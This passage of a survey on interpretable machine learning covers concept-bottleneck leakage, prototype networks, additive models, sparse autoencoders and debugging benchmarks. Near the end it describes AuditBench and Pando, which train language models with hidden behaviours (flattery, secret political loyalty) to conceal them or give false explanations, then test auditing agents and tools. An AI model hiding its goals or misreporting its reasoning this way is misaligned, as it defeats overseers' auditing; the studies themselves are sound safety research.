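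10 × (striped chest) − 10 × (pale eyebrow).

| Invented data | Striped chest | Pale eyebrow | Log-odds | Probability of Savannah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah sparrow | 0.99 | 0.51 | 4.8 | 99% |
| Song sparrow | 0.51 | 0.99 | −4.8 | 1% |
| Song sparrow, stripes corrected | 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Either bird, both corrected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

In the first two rows, every concept prediction and every answer is right. A reader would wrongly conclude from the weights that stripes are evidence for a Savannah sparrow. If a birdwatcher clearly sees the song sparrow's stripes and raises the stripes prediction from 0.51 to 1, the answer becomes wrong. Correcting both concepts reduces the model's accuracy to chance, because the corrections erase the information it was using. Nobody can delete the background either, because it isn't on the list of concepts.

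Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that information can leak through concepts that should be useless for a task. They trained one network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two predictions. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

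The first network had finished training before the odd-even task began, so its training did not reward encoding whether a digit was odd or even. But a soft value also shows how close a picture comes to being classified as a 4, and this closeness differs among the other digits. The second network learned to use these differences.

Leakage can be much greater when both parts train together and the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their tests, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. The answer depends on the third condition only when those two differ, which happens half the time, so a model given only the true values of the two concepts can be right at most 75% of the time, with an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck was right more than 90% of the time and reached an AUC of 0.999.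 Its values for the two named concepts also carried information about the third condition.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found the same problem using the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021). They trained bottleneck models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value.

| Error in the arthritis grade in Margeloiu and colleagues | One concept (range over ten) | All ten concepts |
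|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, the model predicted almost as well from one concept as from all ten. Predicting from the true value of the tenth concept gave an error of 0.80, while predicting from the model's value gave 0.44, so most of the information the model used could not have been about the named property. The researchers also drew saliency maps for the concept "wing pattern" in bird photographs. The maps covered the whole bird, even with independent training, but the researchers warn that the maps may be unreliable.

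### Measuring and reducing leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

For the odd and even digits, this is 19 percentage points. But the measure can miss leakage when the true concepts are very informative. With all ten X-ray concepts, the jointly trained model did much worse than the predictor given the true concept values, so the measure would show no leakage.

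*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and used it to predict "male". The paper's test for such hidden information starts with the concepts whose true values are least correlated with the label. It trains one classifier on their true values and another on their predicted values. If the second classifier performs better, the predicted values contain extra information.

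A more direct remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the sparrow example, both concepts would become 1 for every bird, and the model's inability to tell the species apart would be obvious. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on two datasets whose concepts revealed nothing about the label. Accuracy was high with soft values but fell to about 50% with rounding, as it should.

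*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) goes further and argues that such "hard" bottlenecks have no leakage by definition. Their concepts can still be meaningless. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave a classifier 100 randomly generated yes-or-no concepts, it told odd digits from even ones with 78.3% accuracy, compared with 92.4% for soft values of the same concepts. High accuracy from a hard bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that its concepts are the right ones.

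In independent training, by contrast, the second part of the model learns only from true concept values, so it cannot learn a code such as 0.51 and 0.99. This kept the one-concept X-ray models close to the predictor with the true values. But independent training can also reduce accuracy considerably. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, it led to about four more mistakes per 100 photographs than joint training.

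Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead add a training penalty that discourages each part from keeping information unrelated to its own concept. Newer designs don't always leak less. Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much more a predicted concept revealed about the label than its true value did. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and two later designs, CEM and ProbCBM, scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its low score is no use to a debugger. The measurements come from a single training run.

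There is also a case for tolerating some leakage, as in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). If the list of concepts is incomplete, as in the three-condition test, the leaked information can be valid evidence, and removing it makes the predictions worse. Leakage may therefore be acceptable to someone who only wants accurate predictions, but it is much less acceptable to someone who plans to correct or delete concepts.

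### Prototypes that match for invisible reasons

A ProtoPNet shows people which image patches it scores as similar, but not why. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people. They trained three ProtoPNets on the usual bird photographs.

In the first experiment, the researchers took a bird's-head prototype that the network had correctly matched to the head in a picture, and calculated tiny changes to the picture that would move the match to the bird's stomach. No colour value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so people couldn't see the difference. The network still named the right species, but its explanation no longer made sense. On 200 correctly classified pictures, such changes could move at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of cases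 for one network and 93.0% for another.

Nobody is likely to make such changes by accident, so this is mainly evidence about deliberate attacks. The second experiment is more relevant to debugging. The researchers heavily compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, which left traces that people barely notice. The networks classified 80% to 82% of all test pictures correctly when the researchers also compressed the test pictures of those 100 species, but only 45% to 50% when they compressed none.

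The networks had therefore learned compression as a shortcut, but the prototypes still looked like ordinary parts of birds, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject them. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, by contrast, the people who removed coloured squares could see what was wrong. A model trained on medical scans could develop a similar fault if hospitals stored their scans in different formats.

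The remedies helped, but neither fully solved its problem. For the first problem, the researchers trained networks on pictures with small harmful changes added. This reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34.0% on one network and from 93.0% to 27.0% on the other, but accuracy on normal pictures fell by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. For the second problem, they randomly compressed training pictures of all species. Accuracy on uncompressed pictures rose to between 76% and 78%, and the similarity scores became steadier. This repair is easy and effective, but a developer has to suspect compression first. Testing the network on uncompressed pictures would reveal the problem without any prototypes, and would work equally well on a dense network.

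### One dataset, several sets of curves

Generalised additive models have no dense network behind their terms, so a reader can see everything they compute. But another equally accurate additive model may show something different. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of training these models on ten datasets in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*

On the rearrest data from Broward County, the methods reached almost identical AUCs, between 0.742 and 0.745 for the four discussed here. One showed almost no effect of race, while another, which fits smooth curves called splines, showed a strong effect. The spline model's predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay, while FLAM, a method that favours flat curves, showed no effect of length of stay.

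Such disagreements are possible because features overlap. If two features always have the same value x, the models 2x + 0x and x + x make identical predictions, but only x + x shows an effect of the second feature. The model with almost no race effect came from a method that updates the most useful feature at each step, so correlated features can absorb the influence of race. A reviewer who checked the model's race term would find nothing wrong, and setting that term to zero would change almost nothing. SHAP would probably not help either, because for an additive model it largely returns the model's own curves.

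The choice of method also determines which errors in the data a reader can find. The researchers found two oddities in intensive-care records. Risk drops sharply when a lung measurement is exactly 332, because someone had filled in missing values with that average and doctors mostly skip the measurement for healthier patients. Risk also dips just above blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those levels. This second oddity is the same kind of problem as the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

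| Intensive-care data in Chang and colleagues | EBM (tree-based) | Splines | FLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.834 | 0.828 | 0.834 |
| Shows the drop at the filled-in value | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shows the dips at treatment thresholds | Yes | No | No |

The spline model's plots do not show either problem. But the tree-based models can also show problems that don't exist. When the researchers generated outcomes from a smooth curve, those models still showed a jump near 225 and a drop near 175.

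The researchers recommend tree-based methods as the best overall compromise. They also tested how well each method recovered five kinds of known curve, scoring it from 0 (the worst method tested) to 100 (the best) on each kind and keeping its lowest score. Averaged over six datasets, these lowest scores were 53.8 for FLAM, 52.2 for a tree-based method called XGB, 38.1 for EBM and 35.1 for splines. No method was reliably best, so a cautious analyst would train several kinds of additive model and investigate wherever they disagree. This takes little computation but gives the analyst more plots to read.

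### Information that goes around the readable parts

A *side channel* lets information reach the output without passing through any named part. The hybrid version of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' classifier has one, because its second linear layer reads the original embedding. In Steerling-8B, the unknown concepts and the residual are both side channels.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports that over 84% of the contribution to its predictions comes from the concept module. It is easy to read this as the share that people can understand. But a caption in the post refers to concepts "both supervised or discovered", and the formula in Guide Labs' technical report confirms that the measure includes both kinds. If K, U and R are the contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual to a token's score, the measure is

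(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|).

Suppose the sizes are 7.5 for the known concepts, 1 for the unknown ones and 1.5 for the residual. The measure is then 85%, because it counts known and unknown concepts together. If the sizes are instead 1 for the known concepts and 7.5 for the unknown ones, it is still 85%, although 75% of the total now comes from unknown concepts. The published figure therefore puts no lower limit on the share that comes from known concepts. Reporting their size, |K|, separately would fix this.

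Guide Labs also removed the residual from the trained model and found little change on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the residual matters little for those tasks, but it doesn't test the unknown concepts. A model trained without a residual would score 100% on the measure by construction, but Guide Labs kept the residual to protect performance. Because the residual makes up for whatever the concepts miss, the module labels some of the information passing through it without blocking any.

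To keep the named concepts informative, the developers replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels about half the time, which limits leakage much as independent training does. In a test on a smaller model, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the words that concept promoted. The rating reached about 3.7 with this practice and stayed near 2.6 when the developers phased out the true labels early. They also penalised correlation between the known and unknown parts. That correlation rose late in the main training run, then fell 19% in the next stage after they revised the penalty.

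Low correlation between concepts only partly prevents them from carrying information about each other. Mahinpei and colleagues tested a method that makes concepts uncorrelated and could still predict each concept from the values meant for the others, because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other in ways that correlation doesn't measure. They also added an unlabelled unit to the bottleneck in their three-condition test, which should have represented the missing condition. It did so inconsistently across training runs, and the two named concepts still carried information about that condition. This was a tiny model, so Steerling's unknown concepts may behave better, but including them doesn't guarantee that the named concepts carry only the information they should.

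### Do sparse autoencoders pass the same test?

Post hoc tools can also produce readable parts that mislead. A sparse autoencoder's features can have misleading names, and its reconstruction error can carry information that the features miss. More fundamentally, an autoencoder might look just as good if it had learned much less about the network.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They first created artificial data from known features to check which ones an autoencoder found. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true features.

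They then used activations from real models and built three baselines. Each baseline randomly set either the directions of the autoencoder's features or the pattern of when those features were active, and left that part untrained. The baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders.

| Test in Korznikov and colleagues | Random baselines | Trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
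| Predicting properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing result is the most troubling because it comes closest to a practical task. Trained autoencoders may still learn something useful that these tests are too easy to reveal. But a good score on the tests is evidence for an autoencoder only if it clearly beats such a baseline.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the language model instead. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights could get interpretability ratings surprisingly close to those for fully trained models. Even a random network preserves some of its input's structure, so a feature may respond to a recognisable kind of text without reflecting anything the model has learned.

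These findings weaken claims based on readable features more than they weaken SHIFT's result on the profession classifier, where deleting random features barely helped. But those random features came from the same trained autoencoders as the chosen ones. Repeating SHIFT with autoencoders whose feature directions stay random would show whether its success depends on what the autoencoders learned, or whether a person could do as well by choosing from almost any large set of features.

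## Why matched comparisons are rare

The checks for leakage and for random autoencoders each test one approach by itself. Far fewer experiments compare a transparent model with an equally capable dense model that has the same fault. One reason is that it is hard to make the two models equally capable, and the results are hard to interpret if they aren't. A weaker model makes more mistakes, and probably simpler ones, so testers may find its faults sooner. An edit to a weaker model also has more failures to fix.

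### A better target for editing but a worse model

The Backpack experiments show how comparing gains can mislead. The table gives success rates from Hewitt and colleagues under their strictest limit on damage, which allowed the Backpack's loss on web text to rise by no more than 0.001%.

| Success rate (%) | Backpack before editing | Backpack after editing | GPT-J, never edited |
|---|---|---|---|
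| Capitals | 9.9 | 12.5 | 42.8 |
| Chief executives | 3.1 | 4.7 | 13.6 |
| New people and things | 23.0 | 23.2 | 47.8 |
| Pronouns | 9.2 | 21.2 | 13.6 |
| Rare verbs | 56.4 | 67.0 | 54.5 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3 | 78.2 | 68.9 |
| Average | 29.6 | 34.4 | 40.2 |

Editing raised the Backpack's average by 4.8 points, while the best direct edit of GPT-J gained 1.0. But even at the loosest cap, the edited Backpack scores only 38.2 on these tasks, below the 40.2 that GPT-J scores without any edit.

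The edited Backpack beats GPT-J on three of the six tasks, but it was already ahead on two of them before editing. The edit reversed a GPT-J lead only on pronouns. The Backpack's lead on stereotypes may not reflect any skill. Hewitt and colleagues found that the smallest Pythia models also did very well on stereotypes and pronouns before editing, and concluded that these models had not yet learned the biases.

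More room for improvement doesn't fully explain the Backpack's larger gain. It failed 70.4% of the tests before editing, which removed about 7% of those failures. GPT-J failed 59.8%, and LoRA removed less than 2% of those failures. However, this calculation treats all failures as equally easy to fix, and GPT-J's may be harder, since a model that already gets the famous capitals right has only the obscure ones left to fix.

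A matched comparison must also measure damage on a common scale. Hewitt and colleagues capped the rise in each model's loss at a percentage of that loss, because a rise of 0.01 means more for a model with a loss of 2.3 than for one with a loss of 3.4. A cap of 0.1% allows the first model a rise of 0.0023 and the second a rise of 0.0034.

Unequal error rates also change how people behave in an experiment. Ford and colleagues, in a study of handwritten digits, varied the share of examples that the network misread. Participants rated the correctness of misread digits at 1.23 out of 5 when the network misread 3% of the examples and at 1.99 when it misread 60%. That difference is almost four times the effect of adding explanations in the same experiment. Participants who saw more errors also trusted the network less.

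The 3% group probably saw only one misread digit, so its rating depends heavily on which digit that was. But in the second experiment, ratings of misread digits were also 0.27 higher at a 20% error rate than at 12%. People testing a less accurate transparent model might therefore be more suspicious of the model and more lenient towards each mistake, regardless of its explanations.

### Equal parameters, equal compute or equal loss

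Researchers can match two models in several ways, depending on the question they want to answer. The choice matters most for weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models.

| Held equal | Question answered | Dense partner for a weight-sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Which design is better at a given size? | Has as many weights in total, or as many nonzero weights |
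| Training compute | Which design should a developer with a fixed budget choose? | Is far more capable |
| Loss | Does a readable form help when both models predict equally well? | Costs 100 to 1,000 times less to train and run |

Matching a sparse model to an ordinary one by parameter count is ambiguous. If the sparse model has a billion weights and one in 1,000 is nonzero, the ordinary model could have a billion weights or a million. Neither count accounts for everything that matters. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI widened a sparse model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its predictions improved and its circuits became smaller.

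The 16-fold difference in circuit size came from comparing sparse and dense models with equal loss. The match seems good, because the same tokens tended to be hard for both models, with about as much agreement as between dense models trained from different random starting points. But equal loss doesn't guarantee equal skills. The Backpack matched an ordinary transformer on web text but did worse on grammar.

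Matching by compute instead of loss pairs the sparse model with a much more capable dense model. Suppose that loss falls by 10% each time compute rises tenfold (an invented rate) and that the sparse model has a loss of 2.0. A dense model trained with the same compute would then reach a loss between 1.46 and 1.62. The sparse model could win a debugging test against a dense model with equal loss and still be a poor choice for a developer, who could have had the more capable model for the same money. The developer could also train the dense model with equal loss and spend at least 99% of the budget on post hoc tools. Nobody has compared a sparse model with a dense model analyzed this extensively.

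The difference in compute will probably persist. Graphics processors multiply dense blocks of numbers in specialised units, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues see room for better training methods and software, but they expect dense models to remain more efficient even on hardware built for sparse ones. They aim for future sparse models to be as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Researchers therefore can't yet build a sparse match for a leading current model, whichever quantity they hold equal.

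Researchers could avoid choosing a single match by training several sizes of each design and plotting debugging success against both loss and compute. Readers could then see whether one design is better throughout or only at some sizes. Gao and colleagues drew a similar curve for sparse models, with circuit size in place of debugging success. Plotting debugging success would require another trained model and another group of testers for every point.

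### Cost and the pull of existing models

Readable designs are expensive to train. Hewitt and colleagues call training new models with new architectures "costly", and Gao and colleagues' survey of interpretable language models lists training cost and unstable optimisation among the open problems. A matched experiment also needs a dense model, and preferably several training runs of both.

The cost of training may be one reason matched comparisons are missing, but this is an inference, and it can't be the only reason. Yordanov and colleagues and Guide Labs already had suitable dense models, and editing or steering them would have cost little compared with training, but neither group reported doing so. OpenAI has also released the weights of its sparse models, so other researchers can test those without paying to train them.

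Researchers who develop post hoc tools have a different reason to leave out transparent models. They mostly want to understand models that people already use, and the survey describes post hoc analysis as the long-standing default for complex networks. The tools can then influence which models researchers study next. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested post hoc tools on 720 fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B, chosen partly because sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing software already existed for it. It is plausible, though only an inference, that researchers across the field choose models for this reason, since a newly designed model starts with no such tools.

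The two groups of researchers use different tests, which makes their results hard to combine even when they appear at the same conference. The groups may also publish in different places and not read each other's work, but the evidence for this is weak. The Backpack paper appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2023, a year after ACL published a paper on finding the neurons that store facts in dense models.

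### Few papers test people

Comparing how well models can be debugged usually requires people to debug them, and most papers on explanation have no human participants. Ford and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Keane and Kenny of papers on case-based explanation, which explains a decision by showing similar past cases. About 1% of those papers included adequate user tests.

A larger review gives a similar figure but probably exaggerates the problem. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user test" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported testing their method on people.

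The search would have missed many relevant papers because its list of phrases did not include the very common term "user study". Suh and colleagues note that even ten times as many studies would be only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five of which involved real users. That may be a better estimate for prominent work, since it doesn't depend on the wording of abstracts.

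Suh and colleagues also recorded why some papers mentioned human evaluation but did not include any. One reason was that the model was supposedly explainable by design and so needed no test. This is direct evidence that some developers of readable models assume the design guarantees readability. Suh and colleagues did not count how many papers gave this reason, so it may be uncommon.

Studies with human participants don't necessarily measure debugging either. In some of the 128 papers, researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. In others, they compared the method's explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. A method could do well in any of these studies without helping anyone find a fault.

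### How researchers evaluate readable language models

The survey by Gao and colleagues (ACL 2026) covers five kinds of design. Additive models, concept bottlenecks, the Backpack and sparse transformers are examples of four of them. The fifth is *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each input to a few of many small sub-networks.

Evaluation is the first open problem on the survey's list. The field has no widely accepted definition of interpretability by design and no agreed way to measure it. The usual proxy scores are sparsity, modularity (how far a model divides into separate parts) and disentanglement (how far each part represents only one thing). According to the survey, a sparse model's units can still respond to several unrelated things.

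Proxy scores also make comparisons difficult, because many of them suit only one kind of design. Circuit size is a useful measure for a sparse transformer but much less useful for a concept bottleneck, where it matters more whether each concept means what its name suggests. Researchers could test both designs on finding the same fault, but they can't easily put circuit size and concept accuracy on one scale. This may be one reason developers tend to compare a new design with earlier versions of it, as in the studies of prototype networks.

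The survey recommends using the two approaches together. Post hoc tools can check whether a readable part does what it seems to do, and a readable structure can make post hoc results more accurate. This is sensible, but it requires tests that work with any combination of model and tool.

### Proposals for shared debugging tests

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021). They wanted a public collection of text classifiers with known faults, so that researchers could test different post hoc tools on the same models. Testers could identify the wrong reason a model relied on, choose between a sound and a faulty model, suggest improvements, or look for mislabeled training examples. The last two tasks would be scored by how much the model improved and how many bad labels the testers found.

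The faults come from *decoys*, which are misleading cues added to the training data. Two numbers describe a decoy:

productivity = (examples with the cue that have its most common label) / (all examples with the cue),

coverage = (examples with the cue) / (all examples).

A model is likely to learn a decoy only if the decoy predicts the label better, or more simply, than the legitimate cues do. The decoy should also look natural, or people will notice it in the raw data without any explanation. In one case, researchers removed every negative film review that contained the word "movie". The remaining reviews were unaltered, but "movie" now always appeared with a positive label. The trained model correctly classified only 47.5% of test reviews containing the word, although fewer than 3.3% of the examples contained it.

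Such a rare fault is hard to find one case at a time. Someone who reads explanations for 20 randomly chosen reviews has about a 50% chance of seeing none that contain the word "movie". Idahl and colleagues criticise studies that show testers only cases with the fault, because real debuggers don't know where to look. Selecting the faulty cases in advance also removes an advantage of transparent models. A linear model of word counts has a single weight for "movie", so a reader can notice it by sorting the weights, without first finding a review that contains the word.

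Decoys are also harder to use across different kinds of model. Idahl and colleagues note that a model can't learn a cue based on word order if it only counts words. A dense network could learn it, and then only one of the two models would have the fault. Experimenters therefore need decoys that both designs can learn.

Two benchmarks from 2026 supply large collections of altered models, but all of the models are dense. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the investigated model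 to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

The researchers also found that some tools revealed useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from it. This is another reason to measure whether the investigator finds the fault instead of scoring the tool's output. However, the test was lenient because it allowed ten guesses, and it did not require any repairs.

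*Pando* controls more carefully for what an investigator can learn by asking the model. Each of its models received ten facts and made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of those facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any post hoc tool. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

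*Pando* also suggests a practical way to match capability. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95% of validation cases. A transparent language model could be given the same training and held to the same threshold. It might still be worse than an ordinary model at everything else, but it would be about as good at the task being studied. Investigators could then try to recover the rule from each model with the same number of questions.

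Other proposals would judge an explanation by the results of acting on it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a debugging claim needs a stable part of the model as the suspected cause, a predicted effect of changing it and a clear standard for failure. The bracket counter in the sparse transformer comes close to meeting these requirements, because the researchers predicted which inputs would make it fail. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), a research agenda with no results yet, proposes measuring whether experts such as doctors catch a model's errors and whether the resulting edits fix them. It also proposes predicting and checking side effects.

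*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for measuring repairs. Its benchmark, EvalXRL, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. An AI coding assistant would receive a faulty agent and one explanation method, use the method as often as a budget allowed, and try to repair the agent. The score would be the repaired agent's performance, so the assistant wouldn't have to state the cause of the fault.

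One planned fault makes an agent value later rewards less by lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.3, where a reward r that arrives after n steps is worth γⁿr. Suppose a treasure worth 10 is five steps away and another worth 1 is one step away. An agent without the fault values them at 9.5 and 0.99, so it heads for the larger one. The faulty agent values them at 0.02 and 0.3, so it takes the smaller one. This looks like a sensible preference for nearby treasure, and an assistant has to work out why the agent ignores the larger reward.

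EvalXRL has two controls. In one, the assistant gets no explanation method and works from the code, the agent's parameters and its own experiments. In the other, it gets a written description of the fault. The first matters more because a capable assistant might find a changed γ just by reading the code. Rachum and colleagues have published only the design so far, and they acknowledge that results with an AI assistant may not hold for people.

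This benchmark could score a transparent agent without changes, since the reward measures every kind of agent the same way. Lowering γ would also affect a readable set of rules and a dense network alike, provided both learn from the same rewards. But the current plan covers explanation methods and keeps the faulty agents fixed, so someone would still have to add transparent agents.
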